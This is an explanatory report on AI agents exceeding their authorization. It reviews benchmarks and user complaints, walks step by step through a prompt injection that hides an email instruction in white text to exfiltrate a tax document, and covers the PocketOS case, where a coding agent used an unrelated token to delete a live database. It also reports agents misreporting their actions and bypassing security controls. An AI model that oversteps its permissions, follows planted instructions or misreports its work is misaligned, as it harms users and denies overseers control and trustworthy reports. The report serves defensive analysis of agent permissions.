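Test designers have to define what is forbidden before they can score an agent, and the obvious way to make the scoring fair is to state the limits in the prompt. The test then measures whether the agent obeys stated limits. Users rarely state theirs, so an agent with a perfect score may still misjudge what its user would allow. Obeying stated limits and inferring unstated ones are both worth testing, but a company that publishes only the results for stated limits will make its agent look safer than it is.

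Telling the agent clearly what it may touch seems to help a great deal in a short session, though the user has to think of the right limits in advance. In a long session, compaction may drop these limits, which are among the instructions that summaries lose most often.

How often agents overstepped also depended on their software. OpenHands, which paused to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which had more permissive settings, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%.

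### SNARE's search for failures

Much of the same team then built a system that looks for overstepping. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran four coding agents with five models each, 500 times per combination. In one scenario, the user asks only for a database to be moved to a new layout. All four agent-model combinations in the paper's example copied the live system's credentials into files, although the script could have referred to the credentials without containing them.

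The agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, with rates ranging from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5. The average is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2%, but this is probably a coincidence, because SNARE favours scenarios that have already made the agent overstep.

SNARE sorts its scenarios into 120 groups by the kind of overstepping and how the user has expressed permission. For each group, it represents its estimate of the overstepping rate as a Beta(α, β) distribution, starting with α = β = 1. Each run in which the agent oversteps adds 1 to α, and every other run adds 1 to β. After four oversteps in ten runs, the distribution is Beta(5, 7), with a mean of 5/12, or about 42%. Before each round, SNARE draws a random value from every group's distribution and assigns most of the new runs to the groups with the highest values. It also sets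 a minimum and a maximum number of runs for each kind of overstepping, so that the runs don't all go to one weakness.

This method, called Thompson sampling, finds failures efficiently but raises the measured average rate of overstepping. If half of the groups caused overstepping 5% of the time and the other half 35%, sampling all groups equally would give an average of 20%. Sending three quarters of the runs to the worse half would give 27.5%. SNARE also adds text or files to each scenario to nudge the agent towards overstepping.

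OpenHands had the lowest rates in *Overeager Coding Agents* but the highest single rate in SNARE. SNARE also counts files that the agent adds or deletes without being asked, which may explain part of the reversal. Neither ranking alone is a reliable basis for choosing an agent.

Both papers found that the agent's software, or harness, made more difference than the model. AuthorizationBench found that the model mattered more, with averages between 18.1% and 19.7% for its three harnesses and between 15.4% and 23.7% for its four models. It gave every harness the same task tools and blocked none of the forbidden actions, which probably removed many of the differences between commercial coding agents.

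### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied failures that users had reported themselves. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts about agents mishandling delegated work. These described 6,623 failures, which the model sorted into 23 types that the researchers had defined. Several types concern the boundary between acting and asking:

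| What the user complained about | Share of the 6,623 failures |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| It departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| It did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| It bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% |
| It asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
| It went beyond its role, for example by editing when asked to advise | 0.8% |

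The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that agents kept running without making progress, as AutoGPT did in 2023. Another 10.3% of the failures involved agents that misreported their actions. Misreporting makes overstepping harder to discover, because many users rely on the agent's summary of what it did.

Complaints about agents acting without asking were more than three times as common as complaints about agents asking too much. This may reflect what people bother to post more than how agents behave, since people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question that took a few seconds to answer.

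Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read examples of five types of failure. The types that were more common on Reddit were not the ones that more participants had experienced. Of the 17 people asked about agents bypassing security controls, five had experienced it, although it made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit. Participants also expected the more serious types to be harder to notice, and if they are right, some of the worst overstepping never leads to a complaint.

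### Why there is no everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. The researchers designed the tasks in AuthorizationBench to tempt agents to overstep, so the results don't show how often agents do so in ordinary tasks. The same is true of Cao and colleagues' test, *Overeager Coding Agents* and SNARE. The Reddit study covers real failures but has no count of the tasks that went well, since people seldom post about those.

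None of these studies measured how many ordinary tasks contain the kind of temptation found in AuthorizationBench. If one in 50 does, and agents overstep in 19.2% of those tasks and in no others, they would overstep in about 0.4% of all ordinary tasks, or one in 260. Someone who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would see it happen about once every two weeks. If one task in five contained such a temptation, the rate would be nearly 4%.

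The error could also be in the opposite direction for always-on agents, which work for much longer than five minutes and may go through many compactions. A proper estimate would need records from a random sample of ordinary tasks and the users' judgments of which actions they had authorized.

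## Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Most of these agents overstepped because they misjudged what their users wanted, but an agent can also end up doing what a stranger wants. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent will read, such as an email, web page, shared document, image or code comment, and the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need the owner's password or access to their computer.

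Researchers showed in 2023 that AutoGPT was vulnerable to prompt injection. The best current models resist it much better, but not completely.

### Why models follow instructions in data

Other software had this problem earlier. Attackers used to type database commands into the forms on websites, and careless sites passed the text straight to the database, which ran it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Processors can similarly refuse to execute anything in memory marked as data, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain.

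The harness puts the standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of any emails or web pages into one long text, and the model computes its reply from all of it. The harness usually labels each part with its source, and AI companies train their models to give the user's words priority over words on a web page. But the labels are part of the same text, so they don't strictly separate instructions from other content. Training makes the model less likely to obey an instruction in an email, but can't rule it out.

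A useful agent also can't ignore every instruction it reads, since it has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue in a software project. The page mentions that this issue depends on another one, so the agent reads and summarises both, which is probably what the user would want. They argue that this differs from an attack in where the text came from and how much it changes the task. Current agents have poor information about the source of an instruction, and the model has to judge how much change is acceptable.

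OpenAI's tests suggest that models are worse at resisting planted instructions than at resisting a hostile user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content the agent processed. The attacks also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap.

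### From an email to a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, includes a request to send one of the user's tax documents to an outside address.

1. The harness passes the user's request to the model, which replies with a tool call to fetch the new messages.
2. The harness attaches the user's OAuth token, and the mail server returns everything that arrived that morning, including the stranger's message.
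3. The harness adds the text of the messages to the context. The stranger may have hidden the sentence from the user with white type on a white background, but once the harness strips the formatting, it looks like any other sentence.
4. The model chooses its next action. If it treats the sentence as part of its task, it requests the tax document and then writes a tool call to send it.
5. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the request is in the right format. It attaches the token again, and the mail server accepts the message because the token allows sending.
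6. The harness reports that the message has gone, and the model writes the summary, which may not mention it.

Only the model made a mistake. The harness and the mail server worked as their developers intended, and the server's records show an ordinary email from the user.

### The confused deputy

This kind of computer security failure is named after *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept statistics about its use. Customers could also tell it where to save its debugging output. One customer named a file in the system folder that held billing records. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

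The compiler was a deputy with authority from the company, and it misused that authority for someone who had none. An agent misuses its user's authority in the same way when it sends the user's tax document to a stranger. A permission check would not stop either one, because both the compiler and the agent have permission.

The comparison is weaker for the remedy. Hardy wanted requests to carry their own authority. Instead of naming a file, the customer would give the compiler a permission to write to that file, and a customer without access to the billing records would have no permission to give. This works because the file name reaches the compiler in a known place and from a known customer. A stranger's request reaches the model as one sentence among thousands, in ordinary language, and the resulting tool call doesn't record which sentence prompted it. The harness therefore can't tell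 whether to apply the user's authority or the stranger's.

The compiler also made the same mistake every time it was given that file name, so a programmer could reproduce the fault, fix it and confirm the fix. But a model may follow an injected sentence only one time in ten, or only after somebody rewords it.

### Memory files and messages between agents

An injection normally stops working when its text leaves the context, unless the agent has saved it. If the agent has copied a stranger's false claim into its memory files, the claim can mislead the model in later sessions, even after the original email is deleted. Compaction could have a similar effect if the summary presents the stranger's request as something the user wanted.

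In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li and colleagues base their warning about stored notes on how such agents work rather than on a test. However, the 11 case studies by Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, which supports the warning.

Messages between agents can spread an injection to an agent that never saw the original text. For example, one agent might read web pages and report its findings to another that can send email. If the report includes a planted instruction, the second agent may be more likely to trust it because it came from another agent rather than an unknown website.

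OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one of the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models, describes a test of whether agents follow planted instructions. An agent had a browsing task but no internet connection, only a simulated message board. Messages already on the board encouraged it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% rate is weak evidence of how often it happens in everyday use. But the test shows that a recent model could follow instructions from strangers' agents even when its task did not require it.

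### Injection rates in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, gives separate results for coding, computer use and browsing agents. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts. For browsing, professional testers wrote the attacks. The table shows the results with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attack on it succeeded.

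| Type of agent | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards for coding and computer use were probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The coding figures may understate the risk from a determined attacker, because Gray Swan's tool had been refined on these scenarios against earlier models, not against Opus 5.

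A model can resist injections well in one type of agent and badly in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also report results from a Gray Swan benchmark that covers coding, computer use and other tools. The benchmark grew out of a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted every attack.

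For the benchmark, Gray Swan ran new scenarios and kept attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's card covers 1,130 of these attacks. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. They succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, also with 15 attempts. OpenAI's card uses a larger set of 1,810 attacks. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Sol did worse on OpenAI's set than on Anthropic's, so the larger set is probably harder, and Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%.

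Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. On OpenAI's own indirect attacks, GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest failure rate of the three GPT-5.6 models, at 2.94%, and Sol had the highest. On the Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded against Luna within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, more than twice their rate against Sol.

Newer results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site that keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download. OpenClaw users choose their own model, so someone who picks a free one to save money may be taking a far greater risk.

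### What repeated attempts do

If attack attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack beat Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of the time. The formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for 100. The measured rates were both lower, at 33.6% and 63%.

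The measured rates are lower because attempts aren't independent. Attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed repeatedly in others. In the browser test of Opus 5 without safeguards, about 48 of 1,290 attempts (3.70%) succeeded, all of them in 11 scenarios. About 43% of the attempts in those 11 scenarios succeeded. An attacker will succeed much more often than the average rate in a weak scenario like these, but may never succeed in a more resistant one.

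An attacker can also try many agents at once, without knowing who owns them. If 10,000 agents read the same poisoned web page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its planted instructions, about 20 will.

Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life because real attackers usually can't practise on the system they want to attack, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair point for a company that monitors its agents closely. It is less reassuring for someone whose personal agent reads every incoming email, since a stranger can easily send 15 messages over a month.

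### GrantBox

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, March 2026) found far higher rates. Its test, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for email, files, databases, cloud machines and the like. Earlier tests mostly used simplified imitations. GrantBox runs the servers in a container so that the researchers can restore everything after an attack does damage.

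In GrantBox, a language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason attached. The researchers paired each ordinary request with five malicious ones chosen at random, which gave 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two modes. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent decided each step after seeing the previous result and 79.05% of the time when it wrote a complete plan first, an average of 84.80%.

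Planning helped three of the four models. It reduced the rate for GPT-5 from 90.2% to 71.2%, probably because the model could compare an unexpected request with its plan. Planning slightly raised the rate for DeepSeek-V3, from 85.8% to 87.8%.

These rates don't contradict the system cards, because GrantBox tested older models and added no defences. Some of its attacks made fairly mild requests, such as giving an unfinished task the wrong label, which a model has less reason to refuse than a request to steal data. These can't explain most of the gap, because attacks that destroyed data succeeded about as often as the rest. The paper also doesn't describe how success was judged. Its results are a warning about giving real privileges to an undefended agent, but they are a poor guide to the products now on sale.

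The researchers suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to show this, and the strong results for Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5 are evidence against it.

### Whether training can be enough

Some people expect training to reduce prompt injection to a tolerable level, as filters have done with spam, and recent results give them good reason for optimism. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and rewards them for resisting it while finishing the user's task. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. In Anthropic's coding test with extended thinking, the failure rate fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5.

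Better safeguards have helped too. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4%. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates the evidence, which is zero successful attacks across 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

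The opposing view is that only limits outside the model are sufficient. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard is right 99% of the time, an attacker can still look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong. Nobody can prove that a model will always follow a rule, and attackers can search automatically for wording that makes it fail. Google's servers, by contrast, refuse a request outside an access token's scope, no matter how persuasive the text that led the agent to make it.

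Results from training also carry over unevenly between settings. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was tested without safeguards, 0.45% of attempted attacks succeeded in the coding test and 29.7% in the browser test. Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that it left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times over.

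A low score may mean that the testers didn't find the right attack. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes an outside test of Claude Code's auto mode in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then used a purpose-built attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. His sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that zero was wrong as a general estimate.

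Auto mode's probes and classifier are outside the main model, but they also evaluate text and can be wrong. Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both independently. This protects well against an attack that looks suspicious at either check, but much less against one in which every step looks like normal work.

The case for outside limits is therefore strongest where a fixed rule is enough. An agent that only summarises email doesn't need permission to send any, and without that permission it can't email the tax document to a stranger, even if the model follows a planted instruction. An agent that also answers email must be able to send it. A rule could restrict it to known contacts, but then it couldn't reply to a new customer. For such tasks, the user still depends partly on the model to recognise a stranger's instruction.

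## Which permissions make an agent dangerous

An agent is dangerous when it can access something valuable and affect it in ways nobody can undo, because a single mistake can then cause serious harm. If text from strangers can also steer the agent, and the agent can send information out, an attacker can use the same access to steal data. The longer an agent runs unsupervised, the more damage it can do before anyone steps in.

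Administrator rights are a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is because they cover only one machine. An agent with administrator rights inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, can wipe everything there. If the owner has put no files or credentials in it, they can simply start again from a clean copy. An agent in an ordinary account can do less damage to its computer, but if it holds a token for its owner's mailbox, it can read years of private mail and take over other accounts through password resets.

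A virtual machine protects its owner better than it protects other people, as MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh showed.

Nobody can take back a sent email or a disclosed secret, but whether a deletion is final depends on the service. Until April 2026, the cloud company Railway gave customers who deleted a storage volume (in effect, a disk) on its website 48 hours to change their minds, but deleted the volume immediately if a program sent the request through its API.

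### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The company's founder, Crane, described what happened next in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

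The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume. It searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single deletion request, and Railway's server deleted the volume, which held the live database, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

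Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", with no way to limit it by operation, environment or resource. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts part of this. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project and even one environment within it, and PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. But he doesn't mention a token limited to one type of action, such as managing domains, so Crane seems to have been right that he couldn't limit the token to its purpose.

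The backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them on the same volume. Railway's documentation page *Backups* includes the caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

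Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, though he doesn't say whether the data came from those. Crane could not have counted on a recovery. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS's. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

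Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway has also delayed the deletion of backups.

The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's reply when he asked why it had deleted the volume. It claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits what happened but, like the one Summer Yue got from her agent, is weak evidence of the cause. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* that the deletion was an access control failure. His company sells access controls, but the facts support him, since Crane says the agent already had written rules against destructive commands and they didn't stop it.

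### The same mistake with other permissions

Suppose the agent makes the same wrong guess about the same volume, but PocketOS or Railway has set the permissions differently.

| Permissions | What happens | What PocketOS loses |
|---|---|---|
| Token for the whole account, immediate deletion (the actual case) | Railway deletes the live database | Three months of records, unless Railway can recover them |
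| Token for the whole account, deletion delayed by 48 hours | Railway schedules the deletion | Perhaps a few hours of service, if someone notices in time |
| Token for the staging environment only | Railway refuses, because the volume belongs to the live system | Nothing |
| No Railway credential within the agent's reach | The agent can't make the request | The time a person needs to fix the original problem |

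The model and its instructions are the same in every row, and administrator rights on the developer's computer wouldn't change any of the results.

The staging token restricts the agent only if the agent can't find a broader one. To manage its domains, PocketOS would still have needed a token for the live system, and would have had to keep it somewhere the agent couldn't read.

The 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within minutes, but if a company's data were deleted on a Friday afternoon and it closed for the weekend, the delay would end before anyone returned on Monday. The delay also doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites every booking with a blank or sends a copy of the data to a stranger.

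An agent can make this kind of mistake with access its owner meant it to have. In johanstivenrengifo's *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway user reports asking the integrated agent to analyse a connection error, and says it then deleted the database and the disk holding the data. Nobody has verified this report, and Abdelwahab says Railway's own agent submits destructive changes for the user's review.

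### Why rare mistakes add up

Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions once in every 1,000 tasks, and that the tasks are independent. The rate is illustrative, since no study has measured how often agents overstep in everyday use. The chance of at least one overstep in *n* tasks is then 1 − 0.999^*n*. An owner who gives the agent 20 tasks a day for 250 days, or 5,000 tasks in total, has a 99.3% chance of at least one overstep and should expect about five. The chance passes 50% after 693 tasks, or about 35 days.

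A better model would help, but it would have to be much better to bring the chance over 5,000 tasks below 1%. The rate would have to fall to about one in 500,000.

Over thousands of tasks, an owner can be fairly sure that the agent will overstep, and its permissions limit the harm it can do. Most oversteps do little harm, but suppose that one overstep in 100 would destroy something valuable if the agent's permissions allowed it. Over 5,000 tasks each, about 49 of 1,000 owners would then suffer such a loss. If the permissions didn't allow the destruction, none would, however often the model made the mistake.

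Real mistakes cluster, as successful injections do. Fewer owners therefore have a problem, but those who do have more of them.

### The lethal trifecta

Prompt injection adds an attacker. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users against combining three things in one agent:

- access to their private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model
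- the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data"

If an agent can access private data, read untrusted content and send data out, an attacker can plant an instruction in that content that leads the agent to leak the private data. Removing any one of these three permissions prevents the theft.

A single tool can provide all three. An agent with access to a mailbox can read private correspondence, receive messages from anyone and send replies. Willison imagines an email with instructions for an assistant to forward its user's password reset messages to the attacker and then delete them from the inbox.

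The ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. An agent that can't send email may still be able to open a web address that contains the stolen text. Loading an image or showing the user a link to click can leak data in the same way.

Willison wrote that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent. The best models now resist most attempts, but an agent with all three still relies on that resistance to keep its owner's data private.

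The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison acknowledged this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), noting that injections can do other, nastier things. For example, an email could trick an agent into deleting its owner's files even if the agent has no way to send data out.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers more of these harms. It draws on the trifecta and on an older rule for programmers working on Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser. The older rule, quoted in Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025), allows code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

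Meta's rule applies until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Until then, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the model, for instance by deleting a file or placing an order. If a task requires all three properties in one session, the agent needs at least some supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check.

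Meta gives the example of an agent that handles email. The agent can read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. To restrict C, it can send messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. Each of these limits makes the agent less useful.

Willison liked the rule but soon updated his post to object that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh shows the kind of harm this combination allows. The agent read strangers' comments and published posts, and it didn't need anyone's private files. Nobody has shown that an injection caused the attack.

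The rule also depends on where a session ends. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, but an agent with lasting memory files can carry a stranger's text from one session into the next. Meta also lets an agent browse the web and then switch to internal systems if it turns off communication. The web text is still in the context then, so the switch is safe only if it also prevents the agent from changing anything.

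*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a stricter version. A session would keep every property it had acquired, even after the agent gave up the corresponding permission, because what the agent has read stays in its context. The session would end only when that context was discarded, and the paper assumes that the agent's memory is discarded with it.

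Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. No data left the company, and nobody has identified an attacker. An agent that can access and change live systems satisfies Meta's rule as long as it reads no untrustworthy text, and one of Meta's examples is a coding agent of this kind. Meta says its rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

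### How much autonomy to allow

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the most autonomous agents should not be built. They define these as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". At the lowest of their five levels of autonomy, a program prints what the model writes. At the second level the model chooses between paths in a program, at the third it chooses which tool to use, and at the fourth it decides whether to continue. At the highest level it writes and runs new code.

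Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, marketing and news, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that some benefits grow with autonomy but saw no clear benefit in giving up human control entirely. They relied on their own judgment to sort the claims and didn't measure how often any harm occurs.

Their strongest argument is that an agent able to write its own code, as AutoGPT could with its Python command, isn't limited to the functions its developers provide. PocketOS's agent similarly wrote its own request to Railway's API.

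Their definition is harder to apply because it can be read two ways. The table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include AutoGPT and every coding agent now on sale. But the phrase "beyond predefined constraints" would exempt a coding agent confined to one project with no outside credentials. The position is easier to defend on this narrower reading, where it objects only to code with unrestricted access.

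Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, don't propose a ban. They grade agents by the role left to the user:

1. An operator directs everything the agent does.
2. A collaborator plans and works alongside it.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver is asked only about failures and risky or consequential steps.
5. An observer can only watch and use an emergency off switch.

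*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, which is how well it performs. For example, turning on AutoGPT's continuous mode made the user an observer without changing the model or its commands.

The levels describe how closely a person is involved, but not what the agent can reach. An observer may have nothing to worry about if the agent runs in an empty virtual machine, while a collaborator can lose a database in nine seconds if the agent holds a token that lets it delete the database. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. That is reasonable for agents with the same permissions, but a company that went by level alone could put its strictest controls on the less dangerous agent.

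In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) considers agents whose permissions look harmless separately. If one agent reads web pages and writes notes to a shared file, and another reads the file and pays invoices, a stranger's web page could influence a payment even though neither agent can both read the page and pay. Parisel argues that least privilege misses this risk because it checks each agent's permissions separately.

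To find such combinations, Parisel arranges a company's resources as a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and teams at depth 2. For actions on two different resources, *D* is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both. The "blast radius" between them is *F* / 2^(2*D* + 1), where *F* rises from 1 to at most 2 with the sensitivity of the resources. With *F* at 1, actions in different departments have a blast radius of 1/2, and actions in different teams of one department have 1/8. Each extra level of depth divides the blast radius by four.

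In this model, one agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads or if the two can communicate. The link counts when the largest blast radius among their relevant actions reaches a threshold the company has chosen. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes everything the agents it can influence can do.

This could help a company decide which connections between agents to examine. Parisel presents it as a design tool and doesn't claim that the links it finds have caused harm. The blast radius doesn't measure how destructive an action is, so the distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero. The method would have revealed little about PocketOS, where one agent with one token did all the damage.

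### The case for broad access

Coding agents, like personal assistants, benefit from broad access because nobody can predict what the next task will require. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent connected to GitHub with an older type of token, which gives it about 40 tools in every project its user can access. Sixteen of those tools can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one project takes two read-only tools. But the next task may be to repair a failing program, which requires changing code, and the one after that may involve another project. A token limited to what the first task needs would probably block later ones.

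People who warn about broad access also acknowledge its uses. Willison calls access to private data one of the most common purposes of tools. Meta admits that its rule doesn't fit some of the most sought-after uses, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person to approve each step would defeat the purpose. Companies are also moving towards less supervision. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, in which Claude Code asks for fewer approvals, the default on several of its paid plans.

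Agents sometimes use broad access when they don't need it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

As a compromise, they propose letting permissions expand and contract. An agent would start with a small set and buy temporary additions from a limited budget. The price would rise as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination. If Meta's three properties were the forbidden set, an agent with one of them would pay 1.5 times the basic price. An agent with two would pay three times the basic price and could not buy the third property. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would plan sensibly around such prices.

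Some agents don't need broad access. PocketOS's agent could have done its work in staging without being able to delete the live database. A personal assistant is harder to limit. To rebook a cancelled flight overnight, for example, it needs all three of Meta's properties and has to act unsupervised. Restricting any of the three means the owner loses some of what they wanted from the assistant.

### Common permission sets compared

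The outcomes in this table are the worst that a mistake or a successful injection could plausibly cause. They are not what usually happens.

| Permission set | Worst plausible outcome | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator in an empty virtual machine, no internet | The agent destroys the virtual machine | Yes, from a clean copy |
| The same, with internet access and a public blog | The agent defames or harasses a stranger | The owner can delete the post, but people may have read or copied it |
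| Reading email, with no other tools or way to send data | The agent gives its owner a false summary | Usually, if the owner checks before acting on it |
| Reading email, plus a web browser | The agent leaks private mail or takes over other accounts | The owner may recover the accounts, but the leak is permanent |
| Full mailbox access, including permanent deletion | The agent erases years of mail, or sends damaging messages as the owner | The mail only from a separate copy, the messages not at all |
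| A shop account with a saved card | The agent buys things the owner doesn't want | Often, through cancellations and refunds |
| Ordinary account on the owner's computer, with internet access | The agent deletes personal files or leaks passwords and documents | Deleted files from a backup, but leaked documents not at all |
| Cloud token for a staging environment only | The agent deletes the test system | Yes, by rebuilding it |
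| Cloud token for a whole account, deletion delayed by 48 hours | The agent takes a live service offline or leaks its data | The deletion if someone notices in time, the leak not at all |
| Cloud token for a whole account, immediate deletion | The agent deletes a company's live data and its backups | Only from a separate copy, or if the provider can recover the data |
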